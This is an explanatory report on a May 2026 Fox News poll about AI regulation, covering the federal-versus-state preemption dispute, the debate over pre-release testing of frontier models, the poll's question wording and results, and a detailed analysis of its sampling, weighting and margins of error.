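# The May 2026 Fox News poll on AI regulation

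## What is this poll, and what was Washington arguing about when it was taken?

The May 2026 Fox News poll on AI regulation consists of six questions about artificial intelligence (AI) in a longer national survey of 1,002 registered voters. The survey ran from May 15 to 18, 2026, and Fox News released the AI results on May 28. Of those voters, 78% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting public interests, even if that slows innovation, and 19% chose promoting innovation, even if that increases risks to the public. Fox News (2026) published both figures in its question-by-question results, and the network's news story, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), led with them.

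A Democratic firm, Beacon Research, and a Republican firm, Shaw & Company Research, jointly direct the Fox News Poll. Braun Research conducts the interviews by telephone or through an online form. Pollsters from each party have a say over the questions, though they can still agree on a slanted question. The poll runs in most months. It had run four times in 2026 before May, and some of its trend lines go back to 2005.

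AI took up a small part of the May edition. Most of the questions dealt with President Donald Trump's performance (39% approved, the lowest figure of his second term), the war with Iran, gas prices, welfare fraud and the value of college. The AI questions came near the end. Fox released the results in four batches, starting on May 20, with the AI results last.

Registered voters are the people on the official voter rolls, a smaller group than all adults but larger than the group who will actually vote. The topline is the pollster's document that gives each question's exact wording and the results for the whole sample. Crosstabs are tables that break those results down by group, such as voters under 30 and voters over 65.

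### One national rule or fifty

In the six months before the poll, much of the argument in Washington was about whether the states or the federal government should write the rules for AI. States had acted first. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists state laws on algorithmic discrimination (automated decisions that treat some groups worse than others), deepfakes and transparency about AI. The Trump administration wanted to override many such laws through preemption, the use of federal law or policy to displace state laws on the same subject.

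On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump used the order to put federal agencies to work against those laws:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
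- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and was to make the states on it ineligible for part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
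- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes developers alter a model's truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. Their draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on most matters of data center infrastructure, and on the state's own purchase and use of AI.

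Trump also used the order to argue for a single national rule. He wrote that fifty separate regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. Both points rested on his claim that American companies are in a race with other countries and will lose it if regulation slows them. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, backs a national standard on similar economic and geopolitical grounds. Trump also argued that state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. As an example, he predicted that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force" models to produce false results, but the order cites no instance of this happening.

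The White House published the advisers' recommendations on March 20 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting consumers and children. They would also keep zoning power over data centers and control of their own use of AI. They could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House called inherently interstate, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

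In the same document, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. If Congress followed this recommendation and the one on preemption, states could no longer regulate AI development, and no new regulator would take over the job. This is the strongest case against preemption, because even someone who accepts that fifty sets of rules cost more than one can ask what the single set would contain. The framework does propose age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm among minors. For the most advanced systems, it does little more than ask that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and plan for the dangers.

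Congress had not settled the matter by May. An attempt in 2025 to put preemption into the annual defense bill had failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). Republicans had no single plan. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, a law firm briefing, describes rival approaches in Congress, including a sweeping bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. In *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE expected child safety and workforce measures to move faster than preemption, which divides the parties. With midterm elections due in November, it saw no guarantee that any law would pass soon.

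### Mythos and the plan to test models before release

A second dispute broke out in April over whether the government should examine frontier AI models before their public release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are often called "frontier labs" (Fortune, 2026).

On April 7 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, Willison reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare. It gave access to a group of partners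 for defensive security work, more than 40 of them according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026).

Outside testing mattered because a company has an interest in describing its own product as formidable. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden token, and significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up over earlier frontier systems in a field that was already advancing quickly.

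The alarm put the administration in an awkward position. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to send the Commerce Department the results of their own safety tests before releasing a model. Now his staff were considering something similar. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published on May 4, describes a proposal for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models that federal, state and local governments use. The White House's cyber office had met with industry twice about security the week before. One of Axios's sources said that work began before Mythos, so the model may have sped up a change of mind that had already begun.

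The New York Times reported the same day on a wider idea, an executive order on vetting new models before they reach the market. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that a working group of officials and technology executives would design the process. The options included a formal government review, but some officials preferred to give the government first access to new models without the power to block their release.

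The government already tested some AI models by agreement with their developers. On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do.

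The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, made the plan sound much stricter. In Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he describes a process in which developers must show that future models are safe before releasing them to the public, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, and nobody who favored the lighter version wanted the government to have that power over AI. Within three days, the public had heard about Pentagon tests, voluntary agreements and something like drug approval, while a White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

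Pollsters quickly took up the subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). It asked whether they supported a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI for national security risks before its public release.

Trump also discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, when they met in Beijing just before the Fox interviews. On the flight out, he told reporters that they had talked about "guardrails" for AI and possibly working together on them. They signed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The summit covered technology only lightly, and neither government's official account mentioned it explicitly, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech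 Competition*, from the think tank CSIS. In the Fox poll, 54% of voters disapproved of how Trump had handled the summit and 45% approved.

A voter who answered the phone that weekend could therefore have taken "AI regulation" to mean a state law against biased algorithms, a federal standard that would override such laws, a security test for new models, or an understanding with China, though many probably had none of these in mind.

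### Between the interviews and the release

Two prominent events happened in the ten days between the last interview and the publication of the results. They affected how readers received the poll, but came too late to affect the answers.

The first was the collapse of the testing order. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on May 21. Trump called it off hours beforehand, telling reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Binkley's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

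The draft order was much less strict than drug approval. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) describes voluntary government testing to find and patch weaknesses in public networks and critical infrastructure. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) examine a leaked copy. Most of it directed the government to strengthen its own defenses. For new models, it directed agencies to design a framework that would let developers ask whether a system counted as a "covered frontier model" and then give officials early access. The National Security Agency would lead the classified work of setting the threshold. One clause specified that none of this should be read as a mandatory license.

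The disclaimer did not satisfy the order's opponents. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the president that morning, worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies down. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also played a key part in the lobbying. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that the worry has some merit, since a 90-day review window is a real delay in a fast race and voluntary programs do sometimes become templates for compulsory ones. They think the review is worth the delay, because without a settled process the government will deal with companies through back channels and then overreach after the first serious attack.

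Trump's own coalition was divided over the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. Days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory. The order was still on hold when Fox published the poll results on May 28. Trump signed a version of it on June 2.

The other event came on May 25, when the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, the first pope born in the United States. An encyclical is among the most authoritative teaching documents a pope can issue, and this one concerns human dignity in the age of AI. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, quote his demand for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and for a political system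 that does not abdicate its responsibility. They contrast this demand with the position of an administration that had worked hard to deregulate AI development.

Voters had not yet seen Pope Leo XIV's encyclical when they answered the poll. Leo signed the text on May 15, the day interviewing began, but the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is dated May 25, a week after interviewing ended. Voters may have known his general view, since within days of his election he had named AI as the biggest challenge facing humanity. A reader could easily mistake the results for a response to the pope, because Fox placed a video about his warning to Silicon Valley directly above them in Balara's article.

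## What did the poll ask, and how did voters answer?

Interviewers turned to AI at question 50. They began with "Thinking about AI…" and asked how urgent regulation was, without defining AI or giving an example of a regulation. The topline from Fox News (2026) skips from question 42, on the redrawing of congressional districts, to question 50. Fox was still withholding the questions in between when it released the AI results, so readers could not tell what interviewers had asked about just before AI.

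Of the 1,002 people in the sample, 744 heard the questions over the telephone and 258 read them on a screen. Fox sometimes changes the wording slightly for the screen to make it clearer, but the topline prints one version of each question.

### The six questions

Interviewers asked voters how urgent, if at all, it is for "the government to address artificial intelligence regulation" (question 50). Voters could answer extremely, very, not very or not at all urgent. There was no middle answer such as "somewhat urgent", so voters with a mild opinion had to choose between "very" and "not very".

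In questions 51 to 53, pollsters asked voters how much responsibility the tech industry, the federal government and state governments should each have for regulating AI. The order varied randomly between interviews. Voters rated each separately, so they could assign a great deal of responsibility to all three, or none to any of them.

In Question 54, interviewers asked voters which of two priorities for AI regulation came closer to their view: "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". The question was forced-choice, with no "both" or "not sure" option. If a voter said "both", the interviewer replied "Well, if you had to pick …". Fox rotated the order of the two statements. Question 55 had the same format and was about whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries or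 act independently.

The table gives every result for the full sample.

| Question | Subject | Answers | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Urgency for the government to address AI regulation | Urgent 78% (extremely 40%, very 37%); not urgent 22% (not very 18%, not at all 4%) | 0% |
| 51–53 | Responsibility of the tech industry for regulating AI | Responsible 85% (a great deal 54%, some 31%); not responsible 15% (not much 8%, none at all 7%) | 0% |
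| 51–53 | Responsibility of the federal government | Responsible 85% (a great deal 51%, some 34%); not responsible 15% (not much 9%, none at all 6%) | 0% |
| 51–53 | Responsibility of state governments | Responsible 81% (a great deal 39%, some 42%); not responsible 19% (not much 11%, none at all 8%) | 0% |
| 54 | What AI regulation should prioritize | Protecting public interests 80%; promoting innovation 19% | Under 0.5% |
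| 55 | AI regulation and other countries | Coordinate 51%; act independently 49% | Under 0.5% |

Fox prints "don't know" in parentheses, which pollsters use for an answer that interviewers don't read out but accept if someone volunteers it. Almost nobody volunteered it in this poll, and on the urgency question the figure was zero.

### How 40 and 37 make 78

The two "urgent" answers in the table add up to 77%, but Fox reports a total of 78% because it calculates the total from the exact shares, not the rounded ones. For example, if 40.4% of voters answered "extremely" and 37.4% answered "very", those shares would round to 40% and 37%, but their sum, 77.8%, would round to 78%. Fox notes in the topline that rounding may make a total differ by a point from the sum of its parts.

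The exact total for the sample is between 77.5% and 78%. It must be at least 77.5% because it rounds to 78%. It must also be below 78%, because the two shares that make it up round to 40% and 37%, which puts them below 40.5% and 37.5%.

Rounding also explains why the answers on priorities add up to 99%. For instance, shares of 80.3%, 19.4% and 0.3% would appear in the topline as 80, 19 and an asterisk, which Fox uses for anything below half a percent.

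The headline figures of 78% and 80% come from different questions and describe different groups of voters. Between 58% (78 + 80 − 100) and 78% of voters must have given both answers, but Fox has not published the exact overlap. The figures therefore do not show that 78% of voters urgently want regulation that puts the public first.

### "The government" and "the federal government"

Balara opens her article on the results by writing that most voters find it urgent for "the federal government" to address AI regulation. Interviewers had said only "the government", and she returns to that wording in her next paragraph.

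The extra word matters because of the dispute over preemption. A voter who heard "the government" could have been thinking of the federal government or a state government. The pollsters named the two separately when they asked about responsibility, but not when they asked about urgency. The 78% therefore includes people who want Congress to act and may include people who would rather their own state did, and there is no way to separate them.

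The verb "address" is just as broad, so question 50 measured how soon voters want the government to deal with AI regulation, but not what they want it to do. A voter who wants strict new rules could call it extremely urgent to address the subject, and so could a start-up founder who wants Congress to eliminate fifty sets of state rules. A national sample probably includes far fewer founders than worried citizens, and the answers on priorities suggest that most voters lean toward protection.

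### How the answers compare with the rest of the survey

Some of the other questions help to show how unusual these results are. Fox used the same four steps, from "extremely" to "not at all", on three other subjects in the published results:

| Subject | Extremely | Extremely or very |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency of addressing AI regulation | 40% | 78% |
| How common fraud is in welfare programs | 33% | 71% |
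| Concern about states redrawing congressional districts before the 2026 elections | 26% | 59% |
| Concern about Iran getting a nuclear bomb | 27% | 56% |

AI comes first in both columns, ahead of an Iranian bomb, while the United States was at war with Iran. The comparison is loose, because a person can think the government should act quickly on an issue without worrying about it much. But it shows that voters did not always choose the top two answers.

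A closer parallel to question 54 came earlier in the interview, when voters chose between two priorities for welfare programs, each with a stated downside. 56% chose ensuring benefits for those eligible, even if that means some fraud, while 43% chose preventing fraud, even if some eligible people lose their benefits. The gap was 13 points, compared with 61 points on the AI question. Attaching an "even if" to each option therefore does not by itself produce a lopsided result, although the particular downsides named in the AI question may have helped one side more than the other.

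### Age and party

Balara gives separate results for the youngest and oldest voters on both urgency and priorities, and for the parties on priorities only.

| Group | Urgent to address AI regulation | Put protecting public interests first |
|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 78% | 80% |
| Under 30 | 69% | 66% |
| 65 and over | 84% | 88% |
| Democrats | no figure given | 83% |
| Independents | no figure given | 82% |
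| Republicans | no figure given | 77% |

Age made the bigger difference. Voters under 30 were 15 points less likely than those 65 and over to call the matter urgent, and 22 points less likely to put public interests ahead of innovation. Since so few people in the sample gave no answer, about a third of the youngest voters must have chosen innovation, compared with about one in eight of the oldest.

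Young voters still chose protection by roughly two to one, so the age groups differ only in the size of the majority. Balara reports that majorities in every age group chose protection, but she gives no figures for voters between 30 and 64. That makes it hard to say whether support rises steadily with age or whether voters under 30 differ from all older voters.

She calls the difference a "generational divide", which may be right, but a single survey cannot establish it. People now in their twenties may keep their views for life, or they may come to answer like today's retirees as they age. Pollsters would have to ask the same question over many years to find out. Fox also did not ask voters to explain their answers, so the results fit several explanations. Young voters may use AI more and fear it less, or they may expect less from government.

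The parties were much closer together, with Democrats and Republicans six points apart on priorities, and sampling error could account for much of that gap. Democrats and those leaning Democratic made up 41% of the sample, Republicans and those leaning Republican 40%, and independents and others 19%. All three groups fell between 77% and 83%, so the overall figure would have stayed near 80% even if Fox had reached noticeably more of one party than the other.

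The Republican figure is the most surprising of the three. Question 54 presented voters with a version of the trade-off behind Trump's talk of a race with other countries, and more than three quarters of Republicans chose protection over faster innovation. But interviewers did not mention Trump, China or a race, and Republicans who chose protection might choose differently if the alternative were losing to China.

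Democrats and Republicans nearly agreed on priorities, but most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries.

For other groups, Balara says only that voters "across demographic groups broadly agree" that AI regulation is vital. Her article has no figures by sex, education, race or ideology. It also doesn't break down urgency by party, which would be useful because voters in different parties could share priorities but differ in how urgently they want action.

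### What Fox did not ask

None of the six questions (50 to 55) was about a particular law or proposal. The poll did not ask whether voters supported Trump's order against state AI laws, the White House plan for Congress to preempt those laws, or the testing of new models before release, though all three were being debated that month. Voters who disagreed about preemption could have given the same answers to all six questions.

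The questions didn't name an agency either. Their most specific term was "the federal government," which covers Congress, the president, the Federal Trade Commission and the testers at the Commerce Department. Interviewers also didn't ask whether the government should create a new regulator, which the White House had asked Congress not to do.

The only drawback of regulation that voters heard about was slower innovation. They did not hear how much slower it would be, or what they might miss as a result, such as a cheaper product, a new medicine or a job at a start-up. They also heard nothing about taxes, prices or American competitiveness. The other side of the choice was equally vague. "Risks to the public" might mean a chatbot that harms a child, a wave of layoffs or a cyberattack on a power grid, and "public interests" could cover almost anything a voter values, so people who gave the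 same answer may have had quite different dangers in mind.

Fox also asked about all kinds of AI at once. The term covers software that ranks job applicants, tools that make deepfakes, chatbots that students use for homework, and frontier models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Lawmakers tend to treat these separately, and a voter might want strict rules for one and none for another.

Interviewers also never asked whether the government should regulate AI at all. Every question after the first assumed some regulation and asked who should be responsible for it, what it should prioritize, or whether to coordinate it with other countries. Balara's statement that voters "largely agree AI regulation is needed" is a reasonable inference from the answers on urgency, and an earlier Fox result supports it. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, and 11% chose the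 option that it should not be regulated. The May poll did not offer that option, so voters who opposed regulation could only say it was not urgent or assign no responsibility to anyone.

Finally, the topline has no earlier results for the questions on urgency and priorities. Fox prints Trump's job approval figures back to 2017, so readers can track them from month to month. A single set of AI results from May cannot show whether the alarm over Mythos, or anything else that spring, had made voters more impatient for regulation.

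## How was the poll done, and how precise are its numbers?

Fox's pollsters found the 1,002 voters on a national list of registered voters. According to the methodology statement that Fox News updated in April 2026, the list comes from Aristotle, a company that sells voter data.

### From the voter file to the interview

A national Fox survey takes about four days and follows these steps:

1. The pollsters draw voters at random from the list, so that each state's share of the sample matches its share of registered voters. They draw cellphone and landline numbers separately and remove duplicates.
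2. They text a random part of the cellphone sample a link to an online version of the survey, which each person can use only once. Voters who complete it come off the list of people to call.
3. Interviewers phone the others, and call an unanswered number six times on average.
4. The pollsters screen out anyone who isn't registered. Quotas keep the sample at 53% women and 47% men and set the regional balance.
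5. They weight the answers, where necessary, by age, race, education and area.

Of the 744 telephone interviews in May, 109 were on landlines and 635 on cellphones. The poll had about three telephone interviews for every one online, as Fox polls usually do. It was smaller than usual, since a national Fox survey normally includes about 1,200 voters.

Weighting corrects for groups that are less willing to answer. If people under 30 made up 15% of registered voters but only 12% of those interviewed, the pollsters would count each young person's answers 1.25 times. Fox takes the target share for each group from voter files, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and its own election survey, the Fox News Voter Analysis.

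Fox does not weight by party. People change their party allegiance, so weighting to a fixed balance may hide a real shift. But without party weighting, a chance surplus of one party stays in the results. Republicans and people leaning Republican went from 43% of Fox's April sample to 40% in May, a change that chance alone could produce. The shift makes little difference to the AI results. Even on coordination with other countries, where the parties disagree most, April's party balance would have changed the result by only a fraction of a point.

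### Why it is not a poll of Fox viewers

The poll surveyed voters in general rather than the Fox News audience, and the sample does not look like that audience. It was 41% Democrats and 40% Republicans, including voters who only lean toward a party, or 33% and 34% without them.

Trump's approval rating is another check on the sample. The Fox poll found 39% approval and 61% disapproval. *TrumpWatch 2026, Part III* (2026), published on Electoral-Vote.com the same week, averages nine poll aggregators and gets 38% and 59%. A sample of loyal Fox viewers would almost certainly have rated him higher. People mistake the poll for a survey of Fox viewers often enough that Morris (2026), in *Democrats hit historic high in Fox News Poll as GOP loses ground*, reminded readers that a bipartisan team conducts it.

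### The margin of error

Fox gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 3 percentage points. This is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would move a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the center.

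If 1,002 people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,002), or about 3.1 points. Pollsters usually quote this figure for the whole survey because an even split gives the widest margin. For the 78% who called AI regulation urgent, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1716 / 1,002), or about 2.6 points, for a range of roughly 75% to 81%. For the 80% who put public interests first, it is about 2.5 points.

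The formula is too optimistic for a weighted poll. When some people's answers count more than others', the result depends more heavily on fewer people and varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. A common approximation for the weighting part is

design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

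If half the sample had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the design effect would be 1.25. If all the weights were equal, it would be 1.

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.3 would raise Fox's margins by 14%, from 3.1 points to 3.5 for an evenly split question and from 2.6 to 2.9 for the urgency result. The 1,002 interviews would then give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 770.

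Fox's ±3 almost certainly includes no such allowance. Fox gives no design effect in the topline or the methodology statement, and the simple formula already produces 3.1.

An older Fox poll supports the same conclusion. In September 2024, Fox News (2024) surveyed 1,006 registered voters in Georgia and published a margin of 4.0 points for women and 4.5 for men, apparently rounded to the nearest half point. Under the simple formula, these margins require at least 532 women and 426 men, which is consistent with the sample size. With a design effect of 1.3, they would require about 690 women and 550 men, well over the total number of people Fox interviewed.

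Other pollsters do include the design effect in their margins of error. Marist Poll (2026) states a design effect of 1.29 and builds it into every margin it reports, and CNN (2024) reported one of 1.79 for a survey shortly before the presidential election. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed adults on almost the same days as Fox, and Marquette University (2026) did so a few days later. Both reported wider margins than the simple formula gives, so their design effects can be calculated from those margins.

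| Poll | Sample | Margin by the simple formula | Margin stated | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | ±3.1 | ±3 | Not stated |
| Marquette University, May 2026 | 1,001 adults | ±3.1 | ±3.4 | About 1.2, worked backward |
| Marist Poll, 2026 | 1,155 registered voters | ±2.9 | ±3.3 | 1.29, stated |
| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 adults | ±2.9 | ±3.8 | About 1.7, worked backward |
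| CNN, October 2024 | 1,704 registered voters | ±2.4 | ±3.2 | 1.79, stated |

Fox reported a smaller margin of error than Marquette mostly or entirely because the two polls calculated it differently, since their samples were nearly the same size. Fox describes its weights as minor, so its true design effect may be toward the low end of this table. Even CNN's design effect of 1.79 would widen the margin on the 78% to only about 3.4 points, which would not change the headline result.

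### Which differences between groups are real

Chance matters more when comparing groups, because each group is smaller than the whole sample and both results can be off. The margin for a gap between two separate groups is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where 1 and 2 stand for the two groups. A gap larger than its margin is statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large if the groups really agreed.

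Neither the topline nor Balara's article gives the size of each age group. Fox shows a group's results only if it contains at least 100 people, so there were at least 100 voters under 30. The Georgia poll's margin of error was 6 points for voters aged 65 and over, which corresponds to about 270 people, and 7 points for voters under 35, which corresponds to about 200. Reasonable guesses for the May poll are therefore 120 voters under 30 and 280 aged 65 and over. The topline's percentages imply about 411 Democrats and 401 Republicans.

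| Comparison | Gap in points | Simple margin | Margin with a design effect of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation is urgent: 65 and over against under 30 | 15 | ±9.3 | ±10.6 |
| Protect public interests: 65 and over against under 30 | 22 | ±9.3 | ±10.6 |
| Protect public interests: Democrats against Republicans | 6 | ±5.5 | ±6.3 |
| Coordinate with other countries: Democrats against Republicans | About 20 | ±6.7 | ±7.7 |
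| Coordinate with other countries: 65 and over against under 30 | 5 | ±10.7 | ±12.2 |

The 15-point age gap on urgency is real, even under harsher assumptions. With only 100 young voters, 250 older ones and a design effect as large as CNN's, the gap's margin of error would be about 13.6 points, still less than 15. The size of the gap is much less certain, because with a margin of 9 points it could be anywhere from 6 to 24. The 69% result for young voters alone has a margin of about 8 points.

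The six-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on priorities just exceeds the simple margin of error, but a design effect of 1.2 would widen the margin enough to cover it. Rounding adds more doubt, because the published figures of 83% and 77% could reflect a gap in the sample of anywhere from 5 to 7 points. Balara's statement that Democrats and independents are "somewhat more likely" than Republicans to put the public first describes the sample fairly but is weak evidence about the country. The evidence for the five-point gap between independents and Republicans is even weaker, because the poll included only about 190 independents and the margin on that gap is nearly 7 points.

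Even if the groups agreed on everything, about one comparison in 20 would pass the significance test by chance. This is another reason to be cautious about a result that only just passes, such as the party gap on priorities. The age gaps on urgency and priorities are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The 51% to 49% split on coordinating AI rules with other countries is a statistical tie. Each voter who switches sides changes the lead by twice as much as either share, so the margin of error on the lead is about 6.2 points, three times the lead. Fox would have needed roughly 9,600 interviews to establish a two-point lead. The 20-point party gap in the table, however, is far too large for chance to explain.

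Balara also reports that slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). The same people rated both, so the margin of error on the gap depends on how many gave a great deal to only one of the two. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the three-point gap only if fewer than about 24% of voters did that. Fox has not published that figure, so it is safer to treat the two as level.

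### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which voters were sampled, not for the effects of question wording or any systematic difference between the voters who took part and those who didn't.

Many people ignore unknown numbers or decline to be interviewed. Fox does not publish a response rate in the topline or the methodology statement. Its weighting can correct the share of young voters in the sample, for example, but not any difference in opinion between the young voters who took part and those who didn't.

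Non-response could well have inflated the 78% figure by several points, but it probably did not create the majority. If 70% of all registered voters thought AI regulation urgent, and they were one and a half times as likely to take part as everyone else, the poll would show 78%. A bias of that size is possible, perhaps because people who follow politics closely are more willing to be interviewed and also want more from government. If registered voters were evenly divided, those who saw urgency would have to be about three and a half times as likely to take part to produce the same result. That is hard to believe, because the survey reached AI only at question 50, long after people had agreed to take part.

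The voter file has gaps too. The pollsters can reach only voters with a phone number on file, and some of those numbers will be out of date. Voters who have recently moved or registered are probably harder to reach, and many of them are young. The poll excludes adults who aren't registered to vote.

The telephone and online groups may also have answered differently. People are sometimes reluctant to seem indifferent to a public problem when speaking to an interviewer, and may find it easier to choose "not at all urgent" on a screen. Fox doesn't report the two groups' results separately. If the online group had been ten points less likely to call regulation urgent, the combined 78% would have come from about 81% on the telephone and 71% online.

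Online surveys also have a growing problem with fake respondents. Dimock (2026) lists them, along with synthetic AI surveys, among the current threats to polling in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*. Fox's design gives some protection because nobody can volunteer for the survey and each link goes to a phone number from the voter file. The online form also includes a question to check that people are paying attention, and the pollsters look for respondents who finish unusually fast or give the same answer all the way down a list of questions.

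### Fox's record in elections

Pollsters are usually judged by their election polls, because the official count shows how far off they were. The best-known grades are Nate Silver's, which cover more than 500 pollsters and succeeded the ratings he developed at the site 538, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026). Media Bias/Fact Check's *Credible pollsters used by MBFC* lists Beacon Research and Shaw & Company among pollsters with a grade of B+ or better by Silver's method. This report is secondhand and doesn't give the exact grade.

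Individual results are a rougher guide. Fox's September 2024 poll of Georgia had Kamala Harris leading Trump 51% to 48% in a two-way race, but Trump won the state by about two points. Chance alone could produce a five-point miss on the lead in a sample of that size, and voters also had six weeks to change their minds.

In late July 2026 Fox had Democrats seven points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, close to Silver Bulletin's polling average of 6.4 points. That agreement is not reassuring, because polls that year underestimated the Democrats' lead. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, while the party was on track to win by about 14. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) makes the same criticism but notes that the polls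 did foresee a Democratic wave. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranks five pollsters, not including Fox, on their final Senate surveys, which had average errors from 2.1 to 7.15 points.

Morris attributes most of that miss to likely-voter models, which pollsters use to guess who will vote. He thinks the people in most high-quality samples were politically representative of the public. If he is right, the problem has little bearing on the AI questions, because Fox asked them of registered voters and did not need to predict turnout. If non-response caused more of the miss than he believes, it could have affected the AI results too.

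A pollster's good record in elections would not show that its results on opinion questions are accurate. By November, most voters have chosen a candidate and will act on that choice, and officials count the votes. Some of the people who told Fox that AI regulation was "very urgent" may never have considered the matter before the interviewer asked, and there is no official count to check their answers against.

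## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

There is no official count to check an opinion question against, so the best test is to ask it another way. Several pollsters did so between November 2025 and September 2026, though not as a planned experiment. They worded the choice between caution and speed in quite different ways, and large majorities of voters still chose caution. The wording affected the size of the majority and, apparently, which age group was more cautious.

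### A scale with no "somewhat"

The poll had no "somewhat urgent" option, so most voters with a mild opinion probably chose "very", because in everyday speech "not very urgent" is close to a dismissal. That would inflate the 78% but barely affect the 40% who answered "extremely", because few people with a mild opinion would choose the strongest answer.

Two other surveys give a rough idea of the effect. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) used the same four answer options to measure concern about AI technology, and 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned. The next month, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked about the everyday use of AI and also offered "somewhat" as an answer. According to FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 41% were extremely or very concerned, 31% were somewhat concerned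 and 28% were less concerned than that. If the two samples held the same views, leaving out "somewhat" moved about 22 of those 31 points up to "very" and 9 down, or roughly seven to three. The comparison is loose because FIRE surveyed Americans in general and asked a slightly different question.

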